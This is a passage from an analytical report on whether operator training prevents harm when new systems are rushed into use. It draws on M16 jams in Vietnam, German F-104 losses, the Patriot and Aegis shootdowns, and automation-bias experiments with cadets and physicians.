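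Better cleaning would probably have prevented many of the stuck cartridge cases, and so would a plated chamber, even for a soldier who had no time to clean his rifle. Because either remedy could have prevented the same jam, nobody can divide the harm into a training share and a technical share that add up to 100 per cent. Cleaning also could not restore a corroded chamber. By early 1968 an inspection had found about 65 per cent of the Marines' M16s unserviceable because of pitting.

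An examination would have helped only if it tested whether soldiers could maintain the M16. According to WeaponsMan, a blog that summarises the Army teams' reports, some units had learned to shoot the rifle but had little or no instruction in cleaning it. Those men could have passed a marksmanship test. A better test would have required them to keep a rifle working for several days in wet heat, and might also have shown the Army that the rifle itself needed changes.

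Training did not reach everyone even after the inquiry. When the Army's panel questioned more than 2,000 men in early 1968, 24 per cent said they had received no M16 training before reaching Vietnam and 28 per cent said they had received none since arriving. About 23 per cent were oiling their ammunition, contrary to instructions.

### The Starfighter in West Germany

Lockheed designed the F-104 in the 1950s to fly and climb fast. West Germany chose it in 1958 and wanted the same aircraft to serve as a fighter, a reconnaissance plane and a bomber for both conventional and nuclear weapons. *An HFACS Analysis of German F-104 Starfighter Accidents* (Esser and Ruff-Stahl, 2020) lists equipment this required, including a new radar, an autopilot, an inertial navigation system and two bombing computers.

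F-104 pilots had little margin for error. If a pilot raised the nose too far, the aircraft could suddenly pitch up further, and he needed a lot of height to recover. A bomber pilot flying low to avoid radar had little height to spare.

West Germany had no air force from 1945 to 1955, and few of its people had experience with modern jets. TIME's *West Germany* reports that both pilots and mechanics lacked the training for a plane as complicated as the F-104. Pilots trained at Luke Air Force Base in Arizona and then at Jever, near the North Sea coast, according to 916 Starfighter's *GAF winglosses*, an enthusiasts' record of the fleet. They could fly a lot in Arizona's clear skies but got little practice there in the cloud and fog they would meet at home.

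Deliveries were fast, and most of the 916 aircraft had arrived by the end of 1966. *Norvenich crash 19 June 1962* (2018), a blog post, lists two crashes in 1961, seven in 1962, 12 in 1964 and 28 in 1965. Part of this rise occurred because more aircraft were flying.

The same post says the accident rate peaked at 139 per 100,000 flying hours at the height of the crisis. That rate is unlikely for 1965, when there were 28 crashes, because the fleet would have flown only about 20,000 hours, less than a third of its 30-year annual average. The figure would fit 1962 better, when seven crashes in about 5,000 hours would have produced it.

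Between February 1965 and July 1966, 46 Starfighters crashed and 29 pilots died. In March 1966, NZPA-Reuter's *German Starfighter Row* reported that the opposition would challenge the government over Starfighter losses in a special parliamentary debate that several million people were expected to watch on television.

### Steinhoff's reforms

The air force's commander, General Werner Panitzki, lost his job in 1966 after he said the F-104 purchase was politically motivated. *F-104 Germany's widow maker*, a commentary from Spangdahlem, an American air base in Germany, says his successor, Johannes Steinhoff, immediately grounded the aircraft, at least partly to fit a new ejection seat. Steinhoff also tightened control of the organisation, and he and his deputy, Günther Rall, changed the pilots' training to prepare them better for European conditions.

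The accident rate had fallen to 10.8 per 100,000 hours by the 100th crash, around the end of the 1960s, and TIME gives Steinhoff much of the credit. But pilots and mechanics had also gained several years' experience, and engineers had made technical fixes. Steinhoff also took over after an exceptionally bad period, so some improvement was likely whatever he did. The ejection seat helped pilots survive crashes but could not prevent them.

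The low rate also did not last. Esser and Ruff-Stahl put the rate in the type's later years at roughly 15 to 20 per 100,000 hours. Over its whole career, the fleet lost 292 aircraft in 1,975,646 flying hours, or 14.8 per 100,000, and 116 pilots died.

### Comparing the German losses

| Air force and aircraft | Aircraft lost | Losses per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany, F-104 | 292 of 916 (32 per cent) | 14.8 |
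| West Germany, F-84 | 202 of 558 (36 per cent) | Slightly higher than for the German F-104 |
| United States, F-104 | No comparable count | 30.6 |
| Norway, F-104 | 6 | 10.7 |
| Belgium, F-104 | About 41 of 113 (36 per cent) | No comparable figure |

The F-104 replaced an older American jet, the F-84, in West Germany's fighter-bomber wings. The Germans lost both types at similar rates, so the F-104's design alone could not have caused its losses. The cause may have been something the two had in common, such as inexperienced staff or low flying in bad weather.

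Historic Wings (2012), a popular history site, gives the Norwegian figures, reports that Spain lost no F-104s, and attributes both countries' records to their training and experience. But Spain had only about 20 of the aircraft and flew them mainly as fighters in good weather. Norway's six losses are too few to give a firm rate. Its true rate could plausibly have been from about 4 to 23 per 100,000 hours, a range that includes the German average.

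Other air forces' records suggest that the aircraft itself was a cause of the losses. The US Air Force had far more experience with jets than West Germany did, yet it lost F-104s at about twice the German rate. It flew mostly earlier versions, so the two records are not fully comparable. Neighbouring Belgium, which has similar weather, appears to have lost at least as large a share of its fleet as West Germany, according to approximate figures from *F-104 in Germany*, a discussion on an aviation forum.

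The accident files give the best evidence about causes. Esser and Ruff-Stahl examined 71 German losses between 1978 and 1986 and could establish the cause of 69. In 35 of those 69, no pilot error contributed to the crash. Seventeen of the 35 followed a technical failure of the engine, 11 an engine failure after a bird strike, and seven other technical faults. More pilot training would probably have prevented few of these 35 crashes, although better-trained mechanics might have prevented some of the engine failures.

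About 74 per cent of the other 34 involved errors of basic flying skill, compared with 60 per cent of a group of American military accidents from the 1990s. That fits the F-104's reputation as a difficult aircraft. The sample is weaker evidence about the crisis of 1965 and 1966, when German pilots had less experience and their errors may have caused a larger share of the crashes.

If West Germany had matched Norway's recorded rate throughout, it would have lost roughly 212 aircraft instead of 292, a little over a quarter fewer. Only part of that difference would have come from training. The reduction could have been larger during the crisis, but nobody has analysed those accident files in the same way. Training also caused losses, and 916 Starfighter's *GAF crashes Luke* lists 42 F-104s lost and 22 pilots killed during 20 years of training in Arizona.

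### How a historical case can support a claim about training

As with the reactor and naval aviation reforms, a fall in accidents after new training is by itself weak evidence that the training worked. The evidence is stronger if another user of the same equipment did not introduce the training and improved less over the same period.

In an invented example, one air force retrains its pilots and its loss rate falls from 40 to 15 per 100,000 hours. A neighbour flies the same aircraft without retraining, and its rate falls from 30 to 20. The first rate fell by 25 and the second by 10, so retraining might account for the extra 15. A historian would still have to rule out anything else that changed only in the first air force, such as a new engine part or less low flying.

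Neither real case meets this standard. The 1st Cavalry Division provides a comparison for the M16, but the Army introduced new buffers while it was improving training. The F-104's record can be compared before and after Steinhoff's changes, but he made several at once, and other air forces flew the aircraft in different weather and for different work. Both cases support the claim that unprepared users made matters worse, but they do not show that an examination would have prevented most of the harm.

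A military could get better evidence about AI tools by picking half of its targeting units at random and requiring their analysts to pass an exam before using a new tool. Analysts in the other half would start after ordinary training. If both groups used the same version of the software, the military could plant errors in later exercises and see whether the analysts who had to pass the exam caught more of them.

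### Rushed introductions that went well

Governments hold inquiries into disasters, so historians have far more material on rushed introductions that failed than on ones that worked. If ten out of 40 rushed introductions failed, and investigators wrote about nine of the failures and one success, a reader would think that 90 per cent of rushed introductions fail, when the true figure is 25 per cent.

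Counting how many of the failures had untrained users has the same weakness. Suppose all ten failures had untrained users, but so did 25 of the 30 successes. Untrained users would then have failed in ten of 35 cases, or 29 per cent, and trained users in none of five. This would be weak evidence for training, because even if trained users failed at the same rate as untrained ones, all five of their cases would succeed about 19 per cent of the time.

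Joint STARS, an American radar aircraft that tracks vehicles on the ground, was also rushed into use, but its introduction went well. In January 1991 the US Air Force sent two prototypes to the Gulf War, years before the aircraft was due to enter service. They flew 49 combat missions and helped commanders find Iraqi columns, including at night. However, praise for the aircraft came largely from the services that wanted to buy it, and Iraq could do little to threaten it.

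The project also had advantages that the M16 and the F-104 lacked. It had only two aircraft, so a small group of specialists could run them. Some of the crew had tried the system with Army units in Europe a few months earlier. The manufacturer's engineers also flew on the missions and could deal with faults in flight.

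## What air defence accidents show about trained crews

Air defence is the closest historical match to AI decision support. Software classified an object on the radar, and people had a few minutes at most to accept or reject the result. In 1988 a US Navy crew using the Aegis system shot down an Iranian airliner. In 2003 US Army crews using the Patriot missile system shot down two friendly jets. The crews had completed the training their services required, so the accidents show some limits of qualification.

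### How Patriot selects a target

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where operators watch the radar tracks. The computer can label each track as friendly, unknown or hostile based on its position, speed, electronic emissions and reply to a coded radio query called IFF (identification friend or foe). It also classifies missiles by how they fly. An anti-radiation missile, for example, flies towards the battery because it homes in on the radar's signal.

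Patriot needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft, where mistakes are easier to make. Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, calls its rules "brittle" because they fail in unusual or ambiguous situations.

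When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because crews had too little time to engage ballistic missiles manually. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that the Army's 2002 manual made automatic engagement the default. Hawley says the Army had grown complacent after 1991, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

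### The British Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As it began to descend, a Patriot battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and they shot the aircraft down, killing both airmen.

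The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, lists eight contributory factors. The rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado fitted them. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery couldn't use a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF because nobody had loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

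The inquiry described the crew as fully trained, but the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats rather than Iraqi ones, and had not focused on false alarms. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have stopped classifying it as an anti-radiation missile. They might also have hesitated if they had known more about Iraq, because such missiles usually come from aircraft and Iraq's air force did not fly during the invasion.

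A 2004 press report in the AI Incident Database calls the crew that shot down the Tornado jet inexperienced. The crew could have been both trained and inexperienced, since people can complete a course without seeing many difficult cases. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement.

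### The US Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders kept Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone could check again before anything fired. On 2 April two batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile to their command post. Hawley says there was no missile, and that electromagnetic interference had created a false track. *Machine Failing* explains that Patriot radars could produce such "ghost tracks" when they operated close together and followed the same aircraft.

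The tactical director, the officer in charge at the command post, ordered the launchers to ready status. By Hawley's account, he only wanted to prepare to fire, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired at once. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that two interceptors were involved. Hawley believes that an interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker and found an F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died. UPI (2003) reported that he had named American Patriots as one of his main worries in his last email home.

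Central Command concluded that operators at both batteries and the command post had mistaken the jet for a missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The agreement among these three groups was weak evidence of a threat if interference between the radars had produced both reports. Requiring a second person to approve a strike has the same weakness when both people rely on the same data.

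An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor after launch. Hawley thinks this was unfair, because the crews had done what they were trained to do. They had also been working with unreliable tracks. In another report in the AI Incident Database, a witness named Riggs recalls operators seeing missiles that did not exist, and a technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, running into a command post and shouting at them not to shoot.

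### Why most alarms can be false

Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine caused damage, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. But two of the 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft. Ding counts three of 12 because he includes an American F-16 that fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to the jet.

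The board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1, based on about 41,000 coalition sorties and only the nine missiles that Patriot fired at. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that crews did not fire at six more because of where they were likely to land. With all 15 missiles included, the ratio is about 2,700 to 1.

At either ratio, even very accurate software can give mostly false alarms. Suppose it recognises all nine threatening missiles but mistakes one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile. It would raise 41 false alarms, 82 per cent of its total. If it mistook only one flight in 10,000, about 31 per cent of its alarms would still be false. A crew trained to trust every alarm would be badly prepared for either case.

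The board found three main shortfalls. The encrypted form of IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air defence systems did not share information well, so a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack better than airspace crowded with friendly jets. The board wanted operators to have more control, which would require new software and displays as well as different training.

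### Hawley's account of the training

The commander of the Army's air defence centre asked for help after the shootdowns. He described a Patriot crew's work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley led the study that followed and concluded that the Army had trusted automation naively and had not prepared crews to supervise it.

After 1991, the Army reduced the training and experience level of its Patriot crews. According to Hawley, training before the 2003 war focused too much on certifying crews for duty and too little on developing their skill. A crew could qualify by carrying out set drills correctly. The Army's own board criticised these "rote drills" for leaving out critical thinking. This is a problem for advocates of operator certification, because the Patriot crews were certified by tests of the wrong skills.

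Hawley gives three requirements for using such systems safely:

- Users must accept that the system can be wrong, and learn from experience when to trust it.
- They need long, hands-on training with difficult cases.
- Developers must be able to revise the design as they learn how people use it, before the system is nearly finished.

The first two could be the basis for a better examination, but Hawley doubts how much training can achieve. He writes that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for someone who supervises a nearly autonomous system. People are poor at watching a screen for hours and then stepping in at the right moment. They also lose skills that the automation has taken over, and simulators cannot easily reproduce the extreme situations that would require those skills.

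After 2003, the Army improved its training by including incidents like the shootdowns and teaching operators to question the computer's classifications. But as of 2017 it had not lengthened the training much, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script.

The immediate response in 2003 was much stricter. The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected friendly pilots, but a ballistic missile could hit before permission came. Hawley says the order in effect took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles, so nobody found out how much harm the restriction would have done.

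### How the Navy uses Aegis

Aegis, a ship's air defence system, can do much the same things as Patriot. Its crew can turn on automatic functions separately through sets of rules that the Navy calls doctrine. Some rules send identification friend or foe (IFF) queries within a chosen area, assign identities to tracks or remove weather clutter. A setting called Auto SM, after the Standard Missile, picks out threats and prompts the crew to engage them manually. Auto-Special fires on its own at threats that meet set conditions, although a person can stop it. By contrast, Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing.

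The Navy also involves more people between detecting an aircraft and firing a missile. Several qualified officers and enlisted sailors help identify the aircraft, and they can do this manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. They qualify as they would for other Navy watches. A 1991 training manual warns them that IFF equipment may be faulty and tells them their training never ends.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Navy built in a bias towards human decisions and the Army a bias towards the system. They support this with manuals, staffing and training, but give no accident rates for either service. Their own evidence also makes the contrast less clear. Under the 1991 manual, a crew that is short of time and gets no correct IFF reply must assume the contact is an enemy. A Navy crew that followed this rule might have shot down the Tornado too.

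### The *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. The crew mistook the Airbus for an F-14 fighter. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire about four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar. Two missiles hit it, killing all 290 people on board.

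The ship's data showed the airliner climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. They had reason to expect an attack, because an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the *Stark*, the year before, and intelligence had warned of an Iranian assault that weekend. Official investigations attributed the error mainly to stress and to "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously fit new information to what they already expect.

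Ding puts more weight on the display, which showed the aircraft's altitude but not whether it was climbing or descending. Sailors had to compare readings in their heads or on paper while under attack. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had served in Vietnam on ships with earlier systems. In the mid-1970s he pushed for an indicator of climb or descent, but the company did not include one. By his account, the Navy reviewed the software requirements in a single meeting that lasted a few hours.

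A change of track number may also have misled the crew. The *Vincennes* first labelled the airliner 4474, but the computer may then have switched it to 4131, a number assigned by another American ship. Soon afterwards, 4474 belonged to a US Navy aircraft landing on a distant carrier. A sailor who asked for the altitude of 4474 would have received that aircraft's altitude instead of the airliner's. Alternatively, someone may have mistaken the distance to the airliner, which was falling, for its altitude.

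If the track number caused the error, the crew trusted the number without knowing that its meaning had changed, rather than rejecting the machine's advice. The accident would then be poor evidence of algorithm aversion, or of the Navy's supposed bias towards human judgement.

The crew's qualification did not guarantee skill either. Ding cites a *Newsweek* investigation in which a fellow officer said the tactical officer was uncomfortable with computers and used his screen to hold sticky notes. If that is true, the Navy had approved him for a post without his being able to use the system fully.

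### Training, design and procedure compared

Kahn and colleagues want organisations to set qualification standards for users and retest those users where appropriate. Ding thinks even well-trained crews would have struggled with such badly designed software. The table applies both views to the three shootdowns. Its last three rows are judgements about what might have helped.

| | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 | Iran Air 655, 1988 |
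|---|---|---|---|
| What the system showed | An anti-radiation missile with no IFF reply | A ballistic missile that did not exist | Altitude readings that rose over time |
| What the crew believed | A missile was about to hit their battery | A missile was coming, but readying the launchers would not fire them | An Iranian fighter was descending towards the ship |
| What they had trained for | Generic threats, fast reactions and trust in the system | Much the same drills | Air attacks, but with little experience of Aegis under combat stress |
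| Training that might have helped | Practice with false alarms and Iraqi threats | Practice with ghost tracks and changes of mode | Practice in checking altitude under pressure |
| Design that might have helped | Narrower missile rules and a cockpit warning of IFF failure | A filter for ghost tracks and a separate command to fire | A climb indicator and an alert when a track number changes |
| Procedure that might have helped | Loading the missing codes and routing jets away from batteries | Turning off automatic mode while launchers were on standby | A second sailor reading the altitude independently |

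The Tornado shootdown is the best case for training, though Ding argues that more experienced operators could not have done much with so little time and information. The British inquiry found that a short delay would probably have saved the aircraft, and a crew can learn when to delay. An examiner would have to simulate real attacks as well as false alarms, since a crew that waited during a real anti-radiation missile attack could die.

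Testers already knew that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody corrected the fault or included it in operator training. Ding uses this as evidence of a poor development process, and he is right that the Army and Raytheon should have fixed it. But an examiner with access to the test results could also have tested crews on the fault while they waited for the repair.

Design and procedure look like stronger safeguards than training in the F/A-18 case. Better training might have reminded the tactical director that his order would fire a missile, but a separate firing command would have protected White even if the director forgot. Switching to semi-automatic mode would have done the same without new software. That mode might have slowed the response to a real missile, though probably by much less than the Air Force's later restrictions.

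The *Vincennes* case is harder to judge because nobody has firmly established why the crew reported a descent. A climb indicator would have helped if they could not work out the altitude trend, but it would have been useless if they had called up the wrong aircraft, in which case they needed an alert about the new track number. An independent altitude check by a second sailor might have caught either error, provided that sailor selected the correct track.

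### How much these accidents can prove

Three shootdowns are too few to show which service had the better approach. Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 sorties. If the Navy had run the batteries its own way in an identical war, with the same underlying risk, it would have had about a 14 per cent chance of shooting down none. Even a perfect Navy record in that war would therefore have been weak evidence that its methods were safer.

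The Aegis and Patriot accidents are not closely comparable, because the two services had different missions and the accidents happened 15 years apart. Nobody has counted how many friendly or civilian aircraft Aegis crews identified correctly in similar conditions. The two Patriot shootdowns were also not independent, because commanders had introduced the standby procedure in response to the first one.

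Explanations written after an accident are also easy to fit to the facts. Warnings written beforehand are better evidence, and both sides have one. Hawley says he described the dangers of Patriot's automatic mode in a 1992 paper, and that a specialist on the Army's investigating team later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened. But the paper was not published until after the shootdowns.

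Ding cites a government audit of Aegis testing, based on interviews that ended four months before the *Vincennes* fired. The auditors found that crews in tests could often guess when a threat would come and from where. This supports Ding's complaint about poor development, but it applies equally to operator examinations, because a crew that can predict the test may pass without showing that it can recognise an airliner during a battle.

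## Whether training helps people catch a machine's errors

Unlike accident investigators, researchers can deliberately give people wrong advice and count how often they follow it. They have done this with military cadets, physicians and the general public. Very few have compared people who took a course on AI with similar people who did not, so the experiments show more about how often people miss errors than about how much training helps.

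### The West Point experiment

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues invited 529 cadets at the US Military Academy to take a short online survey, and 236 completed it. Each cadet had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, the cadets judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and part of the picture hidden.

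After most answers, the cadet received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could keep or change the answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in an earlier nine-country survey. The figures for following and rejecting advice cover only AI advice on the five easier aircraft, where a careful viewer could see the right answer.

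| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all trials | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Rejected right advice, as a share of all trials | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |
| Adjusted probability of following wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The adjusted figures are about twice the raw ones because they exclude trials in which the advice was right. They also control for age, sex, practice score, and the person's background in AI and attitude to it. On both measures, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

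The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, so whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them better at accepting good advice. But the rejection rate of about 44 per cent is probably inflated for both groups. The number of trials, 516, is close to the total in which cadets would have received AI advice on an easier aircraft, so it seems to include trials in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who kept a correct answer after the software confirmed it would then be counted as having rejected the advice.

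Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested as when it described the adviser as still in testing. The young people in the public sample hardly distinguished between the two. This is some evidence that the cadets' trust was calibrated, which is encouraging for anyone who wants operators to read a tool's test results.

### Why AI training may not explain the difference

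The West Point students in the experiment made fewer errors, but this does not show that a course caused the difference. The academy selects its students, who get military training as well as lessons on AI and expect to use such tools in combat. Some of them might have resisted bad advice just as well before their first class.

The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little, because recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology and most people still know little about AI. But ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and by 2025 many students had seen a chatbot make things up. The cadets could have learned caution that way, in which case some of the apparent benefit of training came from ordinary experience.

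The cadets were also much better at the task. Each question had two possible answers, so the public's practice score of 52 per cent is about what guessing would produce, and someone who is guessing has a good reason to take advice. The adjusted figures allow for practice scores, but a score out of five measures skill too roughly to remove the whole effect of skill. If the cadets resisted wrong advice because they could see the right answer, the useful training would be in recognising aircraft rather than in AI.

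The result for AI background most weakens the case for AI courses. Cadets scored higher than the public on an index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience. But after the researchers controlled for the other factors, people with higher scores were no less likely to follow wrong advice. If general knowledge of AI had protected the cadets, it should have protected other people too. However, the index is crude. It includes only two quiz questions on AI and does not measure practice with a tool that makes mistakes. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that general knowledge protected the cadets, but not against more specific training.

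The experiment also covers only errors of commission, so it cannot show whether cadets would spot a rocket launcher their tool had missed.

### How a little knowledge can increase reliance

The public sample came from a survey of 9,000 adults in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it more than people who knew nothing, because beginners often overestimate how much they understand.

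The results fit that prediction. People with the least AI background had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. On familiarity alone, meaning having heard or read about AI, the chance rose from 19 to 29 per cent and then fell to 22 per cent.

A two-hour introduction might therefore move a soldier from the bottom of this curve to the middle, making her more willing to accept a machine's advice, including when it is wrong. That would be a reason to test people after a short course rather than assume the course made them safer.

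The survey does not prove that short courses have this effect, because it compared different people instead of following the same people through a course. It also counted changes after both right and wrong advice, and some of those changes were improvements. Few people were near the top of the scale, and only 25 of 9,016 answered both quiz questions correctly, so the fall at the end of the curve is less certain than the rise.

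Knowing more about AI also helped. Horowitz and Kahn looked at people who had done badly in practice and then changed an answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong. About half of these changes were corrections among those with the least AI background, compared with nearly 70 per cent among those with the most. Better-informed people may have been better at judging when to follow advice.

### Physicians who had taken an AI course

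*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for the closest test of trained professionals, a Pakistani trial of automation bias in physicians who use ChatGPT. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

Each physician diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. For half the physicians, chosen at random, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT.

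In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. The gap was 14 percentage points after adjustment. Only half of the cases contained an error, so the loss on the cases with errors was probably about 28 points.

Twenty hours of training is far more than most employers would give a new user, and these physicians still did much worse when the advice was wrong. But the trial does not show that the course failed, because both groups had taken it. Physicians without it might have lost 40 points instead of 28.

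To measure what a course adds, researchers would have to give it to a randomly chosen half of the physicians and then show both halves the same errors. The trial would not need to be large. Suppose training cut the rate of following wrong advice from 18 to 8 per cent, roughly the gap between the public and the cadets. About 175 independent responses to wrong advice in each group would give researchers an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference. Sixty physicians per group, each seeing three flawed cases, would give 180 responses, but the trial would need somewhat more people because responses from the same physician are not independent.

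Other research on trained physicians also doesn't show whether training helps them catch a machine's errors. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial in which all 60 participants had AI training, so there was no untrained group for comparison. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests, from earlier work, that physicians may gain more from a language model when they also get AI training. But this suggestion relies on comparing separate trials with different physicians and tools, and catching errors is a different skill from making good use of correct advice.

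A change to the screen helped physicians who were already trained. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 of them worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a red, amber or green light rating its answer to each case. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the true benefit could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

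The light was based on the average rating of three other language models, which could flag the planted errors because they had not made them. In real use, several models may share a mistake, and a green light would then make it more convincing. Even so, the trial used a proper comparison group to measure the safeguard's effect, though the safeguard was a design change rather than training.

### Expertise in the work itself

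Job expertise seems to protect people from a machine's errors more than knowledge of AI does. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

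| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, all three groups of radiologists did about equally well. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced group gave the right rating more than twice as often as the least experienced, but was still wrong more than half the time. An employer who watched them only on cases where the AI was right would not have seen the difference between the groups.

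Smaller or less direct studies also suggest that people with more expertise catch more of a machine's errors. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, more advanced trainee radiologists had about 91 per cent lower odds of automation bias than less advanced ones. That study had only about 20 participants, who read descriptions of scans rather than the scans themselves. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often. In all this research the experts chose their own careers, so ability and motivation may explain some of the difference.

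Expertise can also make people reluctant to accept an algorithm's advice. Medical Economics reports that this reluctance, known as algorithm aversion, is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. A pass mark for accepting correct advice would be especially useful in certifying them.

These experiments include far more errors than a good tool would make. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists tried an AI tool for reading lung tissue. In 0.6 per cent of observations, they became less accurate after seeing its output, and in 0.2 per cent they adopted a harmful AI error. When errors are rare, a user who misses most of them can still do better with the tool than without it. The same miss rate would be harder to accept in a targeting staff, where one error could kill a family.

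### What operators should learn to check

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) gives a reason to be careful about teaching operators to check the sources a tool cites, though that advice may be reasonable. In the study, 46 physicians answered 70.8 per cent of questions correctly on their own and 82.6 per cent with a language model. They also judged whether each source the model cited supported its answer.

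The physicians were much more willing to adopt the model's answer when they thought at least one source supported it. When their own answer was wrong and the model's was right, they switched to the model's answer 77 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent without a supporting source. But they resisted wrong advice only 35 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent without one. Some of them may have decided to trust the answer first and then read the source generously, so the source may not have caused the whole change. Still, looking at a source clearly did little to protect them from wrong answers.

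Explanations do not reliably protect people from an AI's errors either. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and pictures explaining the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

An operator therefore needs to check the tool's advice against something the tool did not produce or select. A physician could use the patient's own test results, and an analyst could use the raw video or a report from another sensor. A course can teach operators where to look, but their employers have to give them access to these sources and time to check them.

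### Losing skills through using the tool

If expertise helps people catch errors, a tool that weakens their expertise also removes a safeguard. Medical Economics reports that endoscopists, who examine the bowel with a camera, became less skilled after they used AI that highlights possible growths.

In a 2025 study at four centres in Poland, experienced endoscopists found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations before the centres introduced AI. After they had begun using AI for some patients, the rate in examinations done without it fell to 22.4 per cent. If the patients were comparable, the endoscopists missed a growth in about six more patients out of every hundred.

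The researchers did not assign the AI at random, and the patients or the workload may have changed between the two periods. The study also lasted only months, so it does not show whether the skill would keep declining or how quickly practice would restore it. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* cites a review that describes loss of skill as a long-term risk when people have fewer chances to practise.

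This is a reason to requalify targeting staff with the tool switched off. An analyst might do well on an exam in her first month and then spend two years approving labels without looking closely at a vehicle. A test with the tool on could miss the decline in her own skill, because the tool would usually supply the right answer. A short test on unlabelled video would reveal the decline, and regular work without the tool might prevent it.

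### Practice with a tool that fails

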